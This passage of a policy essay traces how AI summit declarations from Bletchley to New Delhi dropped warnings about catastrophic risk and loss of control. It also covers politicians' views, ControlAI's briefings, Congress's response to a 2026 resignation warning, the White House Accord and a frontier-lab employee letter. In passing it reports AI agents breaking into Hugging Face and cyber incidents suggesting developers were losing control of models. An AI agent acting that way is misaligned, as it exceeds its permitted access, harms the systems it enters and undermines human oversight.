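He argued in defence that the chance to get anything in writing might soon have gone. In late 2023 China felt far behind, he said, because American chip controls seemed to be working. Within months its AI companies had regained confidence, and he doubted that even the thin Bletchley text would have been possible by the following May. A vague sentence that China has signed gives later negotiators something to refer back to, and the meetings brought together researchers and officials who would otherwise not have met. Robert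 Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Henshall that rivals can cooperate on a narrow shared interest, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they agreed to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Drexel was sceptical because American diplomats had told him that China tends to put its wider contest with America ahead of such shared interests.

Starting vague and tightening later has a good precedent. The Vienna Convention of 1985 on protecting the ozone layer did not require anybody to cut the chemicals destroying it, but the Montreal Protocol did two years later. But the convention was a treaty with a procedure for strengthening it. Hovi and Sprinz note that if its members could not reach consensus on an amendment, three-quarters of those voting could adopt it. The Bletchley Declaration contains no procedure for changing it and no way to outvote a reluctant government.

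Hovi and Sprinz describe another way a weak start can help. Once a body that requires unanimity has adopted a measure, its most enthusiastic member can veto any attempt to abolish it, so the requirement that made the measure hard to adopt also protects it. This gave the Bletchley Declaration little protection, because it contained no binding rule and each later summit could write a new, weaker declaration without repealing it.

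Much of what Bletchley achieved did not depend on the declaration. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, which tests frontier models, on its own authority, and the United States announced one too. Seven companies published safety policies before the summit, and in Seoul the following year a larger group made pledges about when they would stop developing or deploying a model. But all the countries present at Bletchley supported the expert report that Yoshua Bengio agreed to lead and the plan to meet again. Without China and the developing countries, the report and the later summits would have carried less weight. The vague text helped keep those countries involved, but it gave later hosts no power to tighten it, because any government that had been unwilling to accept stronger wording in 2023 could refuse it again at the next summit.

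## The Paris and New Delhi summits

Governments at first tightened the wording agreed at Bletchley. Transformer's *Leaked* reports that in Seoul in May 2024 they agreed to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations", and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. The Paris statement of February 2025 contains no such proposals, and the word "risk" does not appear in the New Delhi declaration of February 2026.

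Meanwhile, the experts these governments had asked for advice were publishing more warnings. Bengio's panel presented an interim report in Seoul. Nearly 100 experts contributed to its full report, which came out shortly before Paris. In a statement from Anthropic, Amodei noted that the report drew attention to catastrophic misuse and "loss of control". Bengio presented the next edition in New Delhi. According to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), it covers thresholds for dangerous capabilities and safety commitments that take effect once a model reaches them, though the experts admit to large gaps in the evidence.

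### What governments signed in Paris

France held the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. The summit produced the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. The copy from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission as signatories, including China, India, Japan and Brazil. The United States and Britain are missing from the list, as is Saudi Arabia, which had signed at Bletchley.

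The first of the statement's six priorities is wider access to AI, "to reduce digital divides". The others concern trustworthy AI, innovation, jobs, the environment and international cooperation. The most concrete results were a platform for AI projects in the public interest, an observatory to study AI's energy use, and a network of observatories to study its effects on work.

The Paris statement uses the word "risks" once, where the governments promise to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity", which roughly means misinformation. They also call the Bletchley and Seoul summits "essential in progressing international cooperation on AI safety". But they don't repeat the reason for that cooperation or mention that many of the same governments had called AI potentially catastrophic fifteen months earlier.

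Officials had finished the text before the leaders arrived. Transformer obtained a draft dated 30 January, and its article *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* describes the final version as identical. All EU member states had approved the text by the evening of 6 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025).

### Why Washington and London refused

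Vice-President JD Vance told the Paris summit, "I'm not here this morning to talk about A.I. safety." *Vance in First Foreign Speech Tells Europe That U.S. Will Dominate A.I* (2025) reports that he deliberately distanced himself from Bletchley and from the speech Kamala Harris gave at the time. He wanted to talk about opportunities, and he warned foreign governments against "tightening the screws" on American technology companies.

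The US government didn't say exactly why it would not sign. *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration* reports that the US had pushed to remove language about "inclusive and sustainable" AI. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended, cites a report in *The Times* that Washington did not want the statement to refer to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations.

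If that report is right, the French hosts ignored two of the three American demands, because the final text mentions the environment and the UN. Existential risk was already missing from the draft of 30 January, ten days after Donald Trump took office. American officials could have made their demands before then, but hosts who wanted to please them would presumably have cut the other two subjects as well. The omission was therefore probably France's choice. According to Transformer, Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" for which there was "no evidence".

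Britain gave almost the opposite reason for refusing. Its government complained that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". A minister, Baroness Twycross (2025), repeated this in a letter to a fellow peer five months later. The explanation is plausible, since RUSI reports that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". But in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, finds it "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with in the statement. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025).

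Britain's behaviour a year later makes that denial harder to believe. In New Delhi it signed a text with less about global governance than the Paris statement and only vague remarks about security. By its own stated standard, Britain should have refused again. The obvious difference was that the United States signed too, although Britain may also have been reluctant to snub a second host.

### Reactions to the Paris statement

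Amodei called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity". He expected AI systems comparable to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027, and wanted governments to make companies be open about their safety plans. However, he put the need for democracies to lead in AI ahead of AI's security risks, and that lead would also benefit American AI companies such as his own.

Safety researchers were harsher. Stuart Russell called the failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", and the Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said countries had rejected the statement because it was weak. That matches Britain's explanation but not that of the United States, which reportedly wanted even less in the statement.

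Some independent experts welcomed the statement. In *Expert Comment*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green wrote from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI that it was a "welcome shift away" from talk of existential threats. Davies (2025), in *'Devoid of any meaning'*, quotes a different complaint from David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, who thought the text did not deal adequately with "real-world risks and harms" that already existed. His complaint suggests that governments were not only trying to replace speculative dangers with present ones.

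### The New Delhi declaration

India's AI Impact Summit, in February 2026, drew 300,000 people, whereas Bletchley had been a small closed meeting. Its motto was "Welfare for all, Happiness of all", and the Indian government organized the agenda under seven "chakras", or pillars, such as skills, science and access to computing resources. Amlan Mohanty, who advises the government on AI policy, said the summit took "a very expansive view of what safety means", including good data on how AI affects jobs (Jett and Perlo, 2026, *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*).

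At the New Delhi summit, AI companies voluntarily committed to using data to study AI's economic effects and to making their models work better in more languages. *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026) found no overt mention of the earlier summits' efforts on AI risk in either commitment.

The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists as endorsers 87 countries, including the United States, China, Britain and Russia, along with the EU and a UN agricultural fund. The clause closest to a warning says that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The governments also recognise the importance of security, of "industry-led voluntary measures", and of policies that "enable innovation while promoting the public interest". Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy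 and robust AI'* (2026) describes this as a cautious tone on risks from misinformation to new pathogens, but the declaration mentions neither.

As in Paris, officials had settled the wording early. The draft in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), circulated to member states on 10 February, is almost word for word the final text. India published the declaration a day late, on 21 February, saying it had waited to collect more signatures.

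The day before, the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, had told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI", and objected to policy that focuses on "safety and speculative risks" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). The EU, by contrast, presented its endorsement of the same declaration as part of its commitment to "strengthening global AI governance" (European Commission, 2026, *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India*). Both could sign because the text doesn't contain the word "governance". India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, had called for responsible frameworks to govern AI (Kapoor, 2026, *India AI summit*), so the omission probably served the US more than India.

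Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the result "another round of generic voluntary promises". She thought the American signature showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved". Russell was milder than he had been about Paris, calling the commitments "not completely inconsequential". He wanted countries to turn them into binding law.

### What stayed, what weakened and what went

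| Subject | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "risks of AI to information integrity" | "potential security aspects" |
| Loss of control | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Nothing | Nothing |
| Safety | "must be considered across the AI lifecycle" | AI should be "safe, secure and trustworthy" | AI should be "secure, trustworthy and robust" |
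| Action on risk | "identify, understand and as appropriate act" | "keep addressing" risks to information integrity | Understanding security "remains important" |
| Help for poorer countries | Welcomes policies to build AI capacity | The first of six priorities | The main subject |

Loss of control was the first subject to disappear from the summit statements. The Bletchley wording on it was already weaker than the British draft, and later hosts cut it altogether. The Paris statement reduced the language on severe harm to a mention of misinformation, and the New Delhi statement reduced it further, to "aspects." Help for poorer countries, a minor subject in 2023, became more prominent.

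Counting words gives roughly the same result, but it can mislead. "Safety" occurs four times in the Paris statement and never in the New Delhi declaration. One of the four is part of the Bletchley summit's name, and another is in "Trust and Safety", technology companies' usual name for policing abuse on their platforms. The count of zero for New Delhi also slightly exaggerates the change, because "trustworthy and robust" partly overlaps with "safety" in meaning.

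"Security" is a poor substitute for "safety", though. It usually means protecting a system from attackers, and an AI system could resist every attacker and still act against its operators' wishes. Similarly, governments at Bletchley said safety had to be considered throughout the "lifecycle" of AI, but those in New Delhi wanted policies that promoted "the public interest" throughout it, and they put innovation first in the same sentence.

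The New Delhi declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and applies it to nearly every initiative. It omits all three subjects that Washington reportedly wanted removed from the Paris text: the environment, the UN and existential risk. It does mention AI's demands on energy and natural resources. It also omits human rights, which appear in both earlier texts. Whoever softened the declaration was evidently concerned with more than talk of extinction.

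### Outside the plenary

Delegates in Paris who wanted to discuss extreme risk mostly had to do so outside the main sessions. Ó hÉigeartaigh describes presentations on security threats and company safety plans that the participating organisations hastily arranged in hotels around the city. Discussion of Bengio's report took place in a back room. Chinese experts in Paris called for cooperation on reducing AI risk, though Ó hÉigeartaigh doesn't say whether they spoke for their government.

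In New Delhi, more than 250 people from government, industry and universities attended a side event on how far safety measures lag behind the technology, according to Newswav's *"GenAI risks overtake safety systems," says tech experts*. On the main stage, Altman warned that the world might be "only a couple of years away from early forms of superintelligence". Hassabis expected AGI within five years. Perrigo suggests that this halved his earlier forecast, but before the Paris summit Transformer had already quoted Hassabis as saying "three to five years".

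Russell gave the most direct account of a private belief. He told AFP in New Delhi that he believed the heads of the main AI companies all want to "disarm" but cannot alone, because investors would fire them. He said some had stated this publicly, while others "told it to me privately" (NDTV, *AI Arms Race Is 'Russian Roulette With Humanity,' Warns Top Researcher*, 2026). This is second-hand evidence from someone who campaigns for regulation, and it concerns executives, who did not write the declaration.

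Anonymous comments to journalists contain much less about hidden fear. Before Paris, an unnamed governance expert told Transformer that governments would be "inexcusably derelict" if they did not declare that they would prepare for AGI. In New Delhi, unnamed delegates told Perrigo that they doubted India's sincerity about inclusion and feared dependence on American technology. BOOM's *India's AI Summit Was a Trade Fair Dressed in Sanskrit* quotes a *Fortune* report in which other unnamed policymakers saw the summit as "a natural progression" from Paris. None of these accounts describes an official who feared catastrophe and signed a mild text anyway. The sample is tiny, but people who speak anonymously have less reason to hide such a fear.

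### How much of the shift hides a belief

The host's priorities best explain the Paris text. France had renamed the meeting an "Action" summit and widened its agenda to innovation and economic opportunity. It also left extreme risk out of its draft and kept to that draft even though the United States and Britain would not sign. Weakening the passages on risk won France nothing from the Americans, who disliked the words on inclusion and sustainability. The law of the least ambitious program fits less well, since under it a text this weak on risk should have been easy for everyone to sign.

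The change of government in Washington matters more for New Delhi. President Biden's administration had accepted the word "catastrophic" in 2023, but President Trump's objected to the whole subject of AI risk. India wanted as many signatures as possible, and it got the American one with a text full of voluntary measures. MeriTalk notes that this approach matches the Trump administration's position. No published document shows that American officials dictated the wording, and India may have anticipated what they would accept.

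Both hosts also used their summits to attract investment. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI and promised companies plentiful electricity. India's technology minister expected more than $200 billion over two years. A government that wants investors to build data centres has a reason not to describe AI as potentially catastrophic in the same week. In New Delhi, Kratsios also announced finance for developing countries that import American AI, which gave them a reason not to antagonise the US government. But it is hard to separate this motive from the hosts' other priorities, and nobody has produced evidence that a government changed the wording of a statement to secure investment.

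Many governments also care more about getting access to AI than about preventing extreme risks from it. Brookings attributes the shift to a widespread wish to "get in on AI" and to countries' fear of being left out. At least 58 of the 87 countries that endorsed the New Delhi declaration had never signed the Bletchley one, so most of the endorsers had no earlier warning to retreat from.

A text about priorities is poor evidence of what its signers think is likely, as is UCL's question about researchers' greatest worry. A government that fears catastrophe may still put access first because it can do more about access. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Perrigo that companies build frontier systems in the United States, "a little bit in China, and basically nowhere else". Most signatories have little influence over how those companies train their models but may be able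 to bargain for access to them.

This explains the new emphasis on access better than it explains the missing warning. The Bletchley declaration had covered both subjects, and India, Brazil and Nigeria had signed it. A sentence about severe harm would not have weakened the passages on skills or languages. Leaving it out was consistent with what the White House and the French organisers said in public, but not with what Britain said. Four months before New Delhi, the head of MI5 had warned of AI systems that might evade human control, and his government then signed a declaration that did not mention them. But officials who say such things openly at home are hardly hiding a belief when they leave them out of a joint text. They may have thought the point was not worth a dispute with Washington or New Delhi.

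The draft of 10 February is labelled "revised". An earlier version, or the comments governments sent India on it, could show whether any government asked India to restore the Bletchley warning.

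## Elected officials in Washington and London

A politician who signs a mild declaration on AI may be hiding alarm or may simply not be alarmed. Surveys, accounts from people who brief politicians, and the US Congress's reaction to Coxon's resignation reveal many politicians who had hardly thought about the subject, and very few who can be shown to have feared catastrophe and kept quiet.

### Surveys of officials and their staff

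*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys that put the same questions to elected officials from American counties, cities and townships, 524 in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, so the results show how officials' opinions changed as AI became widely known.

| Local officials' answers | 2022 | 2023 |
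|---|---|---|
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI should be regulated (all officials) | 56% | 74% |
| AI should be regulated (Republicans) | 43% | 68% |
| AI should be regulated (Democrats) | 75% | 84% |

These officials were worried, but mostly about things other than extinction. For 2025 to 2050, 83% expected more surveillance, 69% more misinformation and 53% a threat to American democracy. None of the study's main findings concerns extinction or loss of control. About half (52%) said they weren't well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and roughly a quarter answered "don't know" when asked how it would affect the chance of a war between great powers, so an official who never mentions catastrophe may have no opinion about it.

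Local officials from both parties had similar expectations about most of AI's risks and benefits, but the Democrats wanted more regulation. Party loyalty therefore seems to affect what politicians want done about AI more than what they expect from it. If the same is true in Congress, a Republican who opposes new rules isn't necessarily less worried than a Democrat who supports them. But local officials are under less pressure from party leaders and donors than members of Congress are, and most of them (57%) didn't expect to make any decisions about AI in the next few years.

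Before the September warnings, the news site NOTUS compiled the public positions on AI of 256 members of Congress. *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* sorted them by their statements and bills. It classed nearly 70% of the Republicans as generally positive about AI and nearly 60% of the Democrats as generally critical.

When the reporter, Anusha Mathur, emailed members to check her labels, anxious staff called to say that "critical" was too simple, and she ended up with a dozen fewer Democrats in that category. One was Dave Min of California, who had said at a public discussion that without action on AI "we're going to have a revolution on our hands". His reply to Mathur praised "tremendous innovation that is exciting in so many ways" before it mentioned safety and jobs. Darrell West, a Brookings researcher, told her that AI companies were spending heavily on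 the 2026 elections, which would give members a reason to sound milder. Even so, both of Min's statements were public, and neither was about extinction. The exchange shows that his office cared about the label, but it doesn't show which version he believes.

A newer survey of congressional aides is less helpful. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026), 57% of aides wanted a combination of federal and state rules for AI. Aides could hold that view about who should regulate AI whether they thought the technology was harmless or deadly.

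### What British politicians say when someone briefs them

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has been briefing British politicians since late 2024. Its policy adviser Leticia García Martínez has published two firsthand accounts of the meetings, written partly to encourage other campaigners.

In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) estimates that 80 to 85% of the politicians briefed were only somewhat familiar with AI and had mostly used it for basic tasks such as help with a speech. A staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" One politician, after hearing about the risks, was confident that a company's board would stop it from building anything too dangerous, because "that is what boards are for". These people don't sound as if they were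 hiding a fear. ControlAI likewise states on its website, *Superintelligent AI*, that most lawmakers have never heard of superintelligent AI or its risks. This claim helps justify the briefings, but ControlAI doesn't say that politicians privately agree with it, which a campaign would also like to be able to say.

ControlAI asks each politician it meets to sign a statement. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author, reports that 125 had signed by 5 May 2026, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Both belong to a community that works with ControlAI, and they declare the conflict of interest. Fortune (2026) also reported more than 125 signers in July, and ControlAI's website has since given the same figure. The paper's estimate that the signers make up about 8.9% of all parliamentarians looks too high, because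 it seems to include the 32 signers from the other legislatures but not those legislatures' seats. At Westminster alone, the share is between 6 and 7%.

The statement also commits its signers to less than its supporters suggest. It begins by saying that Nobel laureates, scientists and company leaders "have stated" that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. This only reports the 2023 statement, so someone who thinks the laureates are wrong could sign it. The signers do say in their own name that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", and they call for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. A signature is still better evidence of what a politician believes than a friendly meeting is, because, as García Martínez notes, politicians are usually too polite to tell a visitor that her argument is stupid.

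The campaign's history looks at first like a case of pluralistic ignorance. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, her second account, García Martínez recalls that when ControlAI first showed its text to staffers and MPs, they all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". The first ten signatures were the hardest to get, because early supporters thought they were taking a bigger risk. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing their colleagues and each new signature took less work. The share of politicians who signed after a meeting also rose, from one in three in García Martínez's first account to nearly one in two in lgonza's, if both counted the same way.

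But pluralistic ignorance requires people to hold the view already, and most of these politicians had barely encountered it before the briefing. The staffers and MPs misjudged how their colleagues would react to the argument, not what those colleagues secretly thought. Growing support did make signing feel safer, but it also coincided with more capable AI, more press coverage and a more practised pitch, any of which could have changed minds.

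Ministers have more to lose than other politicians by departing from government policy, so they are probably more likely to hide their worries. Some have spoken openly anyway, as Peter Kyle did about loss of control while he was technology secretary. Viscount Camrose, who was minister for AI when Britain hosted the Bletchley summit, is among the most prominent supporters on ControlAI's website, but his signature doesn't show whether he held the same view in office.

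The British government's reluctance is easier to see in its policy. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill drafted by ControlAI to prevent the development of superintelligence (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*). Bills from individual members rarely become law without the government's help. In September more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back this one, and the government replied that it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). A month later, Breese (2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*) reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far its rules should go, and even on which risks they should address. That points to real disagreement, and a government can reject a ban while taking the danger seriously.

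Ministers also hear far more from the industry than from its critics. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and AI companies or their allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. At the technology department, industry voices outnumbered all others by nearly nine to one. lgonza accepts that meeting companies is part of a minister's job and doesn't prove undue influence. Even so, a minister with these meetings could easily hear a lot about AI and little about extinction risk.

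### Why a worried politician may do nothing

Even a politician who is convinced of the danger has little to gain by acting on it. Warnings that a new technology will soon end the world sound like religious prophecy, and the politician also has to deal with wars, prices and hospital waiting lists. Experts disagree, so whichever group the politician believes, another will call the resulting policy foolish.

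Nobody would know if a law had prevented a catastrophe, either. Suppose a law cuts the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 9%. Out of 100 equally likely futures, 90 would have been safe without the law and nine end in catastrophe despite it. The law prevents a catastrophe in the remaining one, but the people living in it can't distinguish it from the other 90. In all 91 safe futures, opponents can point to the law's burdens and ask what it achieved. The people who asked for the law may not be grateful either, since they will probably regard a reduction of one percentage point as a start.

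A politician in this position can believe the warnings, say so when asked and spend her time on something else, all without lying. From outside, she will look like a colleague who never believed them. Some politicians also have too few staff to study the subject. In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026), one senior Democrat said "it would be a waste" for staff to learn a lot about AI when a special committee could do it instead.

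### Congress before and after the September warnings

Coxon posted his warning on Tuesday 8 September 2026, and several of his former colleagues at Anthropic publicly agreed with it. By Friday, Solender found, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Most were Democrats, but Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session on AI. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, showed no sign of urgency. The House had four working days left before the November elections, and he planned to use some of that time on a narrow bill about data centres.

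If members had been hiding their fears, the warnings should have led some who had previously said nothing to speak up. Records exist for a few members from both before and after the warnings.

| Member | Before the warnings | In the days after |
|---|---|---|
| Ted Lieu (Democrat) | Signed the 2023 extinction statement | Promoted his bill to require a human-operated "kill switch" |
| Bernie Sanders (independent) | Backed a moratorium on AI data centres; denied that AI was "inherently bad" | Promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence |
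| Greg Landsman (Democrat) | Wanted protection from data-centre costs and harmful chatbots | Called regulating AI "so straightforward" |
| Ted Cruz (Republican) | Wanted light regulation to stay ahead of China | Pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks" |

Lieu, Sanders and Landsman already wanted action, and the warnings gave them an occasion to ask for it more loudly. Other legislators wanted action too. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on American and British bills against superintelligence the day Coxon posted. In the spring, the Republican senator Josh Hawley had told Raw Story that "there needs to be legislation" (*Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, 2026). At an earlier House hearing, described in Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi had said that no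 AI, American or Chinese, should be released "until we know it's safe".

Some members may nevertheless have changed their minds. Three days is too short to study the technical arguments, but long enough to learn that the people building AI say it might kill everyone, which is evidence of the risk. The same news also made it easier to speak, because a member could now quote Anthropic's own staff instead of vouching for the claim personally. To tell whether members changed their minds or just became more willing to say what they already believed, one would need to know what they had been telling their aides in August.

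Coxon was one of several influences on Congress that week. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, attributes much of Congress's interest in AI to the summer's cyber incidents, which had raised fears that developers were losing control of their models. With elections two months away, members also had a reason to speak publicly about whatever voters were discussing.

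The one lawmaker whom Solender quotes anonymously on the warnings themselves was calmer than the public mood. This person, the senior Democrat on a House or Senate committee, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. Democrats were under pressure that week to sound alarmed, so anonymity may have made it easier to admit doubt. A single lawmaker proves little about Congress, but if many members were hiding their fear, anonymous comments should sound more alarmed than public ones.

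Republicans soon came under pressure in the other direction. On 14 September President Trump called the fear of AI a hoax, and nine days later Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reported that several Republicans thought the warnings were a way to make money. Senator Rick Scott said that companies asking for regulation want to keep out competitors. Senator Ted Budd wondered whether AI developers were "generating their own demand for future security products". Cruz complained of "rent-seeking by giant companies", meaning that the companies wanted the government to protect their dominance.

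Cruz is the useful case because he spoke both before and after the president did. BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026) reports that he brought up the legislation on "catastrophic risks" on a television talk show. By 23 September he was talking about corporate greed. The two remarks are compatible, since a senator can think that AI poses catastrophic risks and also that the largest companies want to write the rules for their own benefit. He was also speaking in different settings, first to a daytime television audience and then to a reporter in a corridor. And his suspicion of the companies fits the light regulation he had favoured all along. His remarks therefore don't show that Trump's intervention had made it politically riskier for a Republican to express concern.

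Critics had made the same charge of self-interest against the signers of the 2023 statement. The charge fits large companies better than it fits Coxon, who gave up his equity. Scott made a better point when he said that nobody with a family should build something that would kill that family. The usual reply appeals to competition, but Scott could fairly answer that everyone in the race makes the same argument. Budd saw no need to slow down, since China wasn't, but even he wanted the companies to concentrate their engineers on safety.

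### President Trump and the White House Accord

Trump's public position changed considerably in the ten weeks after Coxon's post. On 10 September he said he had no concerns about AI wiping out humanity. Four days later he wrote on his social network, "I am the Hoax Buster," and said the latest hoax was that AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World" (RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026)). He compared it to warnings about climate change. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he described efforts to limit AI as part of a conspiracy and presented himself as a sufficient guardrail. On 21 September he still insisted that robots would not be attacking anyone soon, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026).

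Eight days after that, he and the heads of the largest AI companies agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI of every kind, so the title does not refer specifically to systems cleverer than people. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, says the commitments include internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also lists protection against AI systems gaining access they were not meant to have, and a plan for a ten-person board to oversee safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

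On 4 October Trump announced a government task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In early November he said, "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but said "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

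These statements contradict one another less than they seem to. Trump called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a hoax, and he could still find it absurd while accepting that AI helps hackers. He also preferred voluntary measures to binding ones throughout. The clearest change was in how he talked about limits, which he treated as a conspiracy in September and as tolerable in November. The midterm elections, the companies, his intelligence officials or a real change of mind could each explain that. No leaked memo, sworn testimony or account from an adviser has shown what he privately thinks about extinction, and his public remarks fit several beliefs.

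The Accord reveals more about the companies that joined it, which included Anthropic and OpenAI. Their chief executives, Amodei and Altman, had both publicly supported pacing AI development about two weeks before they signed their companies up to an agreement to press ahead. As the consensus explanation predicts, they went further when they spoke for themselves than in a text that also had to suit Trump, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. But they also had commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the White House, and nobody has published earlier drafts that would show whether either company asked for more.

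According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to give the Accord legal force. So far it has only set deadlines. On 3 December it said that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with minimum standards for internal controls to follow by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). The companies' promise is not legally binding, but it is easier to check than almost anything in the declarations from Bletchley, Paris or New Delhi, because each company either will or will not have an auditor on 1 January.

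## The 2026 employee letter and the resignation of Jacob Coxon

Many of the politicians who said little about extinction had hardly thought about it. Employees of frontier AI companies know the arguments well and could lose their jobs for embarrassing an employer, so they are more likely to have unspoken fears. In 2026 many of them spoke up, cautiously in a joint letter in July and far more bluntly in September, after Coxon resigned. They may have had these fears for a long time, but they may also have grown more frightened that summer or copied one another.

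### How one cautious person can silence a group

The sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed the threshold model in 1978 to explain why one crowd riots and a very similar one goes home. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person joins in. Kuran later used the idea to explain why revolutions surprise even the people who take part in them.

Suppose all 100 employees of a company privately think AI might kill everyone. The boldest will say so before anyone else has. The second will speak once one other person has, the third once two have, and so on up to the most cautious, who needs to hear from all 99 others. Once the boldest speaks, the second follows, then the third, until all 100 have spoken.

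Suppose that in another company the second employee needs two people to speak first instead of one. The boldest employee speaks and nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting for at least two. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51, and an anonymous survey would find the same fear in both companies. But an outsider would think that the first company was in revolt and that the second had one eccentric employee.

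In Kuran's version, people speak when the discomfort of hiding a belief outweighs the penalty they expect for voicing it, and the penalty shrinks as more people speak. An employee's threshold can drop because she has become more frightened of AI or because her employer has become more tolerant. Who has spoken may also matter, since one chief scientist might encourage a junior engineer more than fifty other engineers would.

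A petition could succeed at the second company if the organisers privately asked each employee whether she would sign provided that 99 others did. All 100 could then agree without anyone having to be the second to sign.

Nobody can measure thresholds in advance, so almost any outburst fits the model afterwards. Showing that the model is the right explanation requires evidence that people already held the belief and spoke because others had.

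### The letter of July 2026

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, employees of several frontier AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints it in full. The signers' only request is that the US government back international work on the technical and regulatory means "to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. They fear that once AI systems can do AI research, progress could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems".

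The letter's signers don't ask any company to slow down now. They also don't say what should trigger a slowdown, who would order it or how long it should last, and they don't mention extinction.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains a saved copy of the first day's list, with 1,134 signers, 867 named and 267 anonymous. Of these, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI chief scientist Pachocki, Meta AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. Altman and Hassabis are not on the list. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

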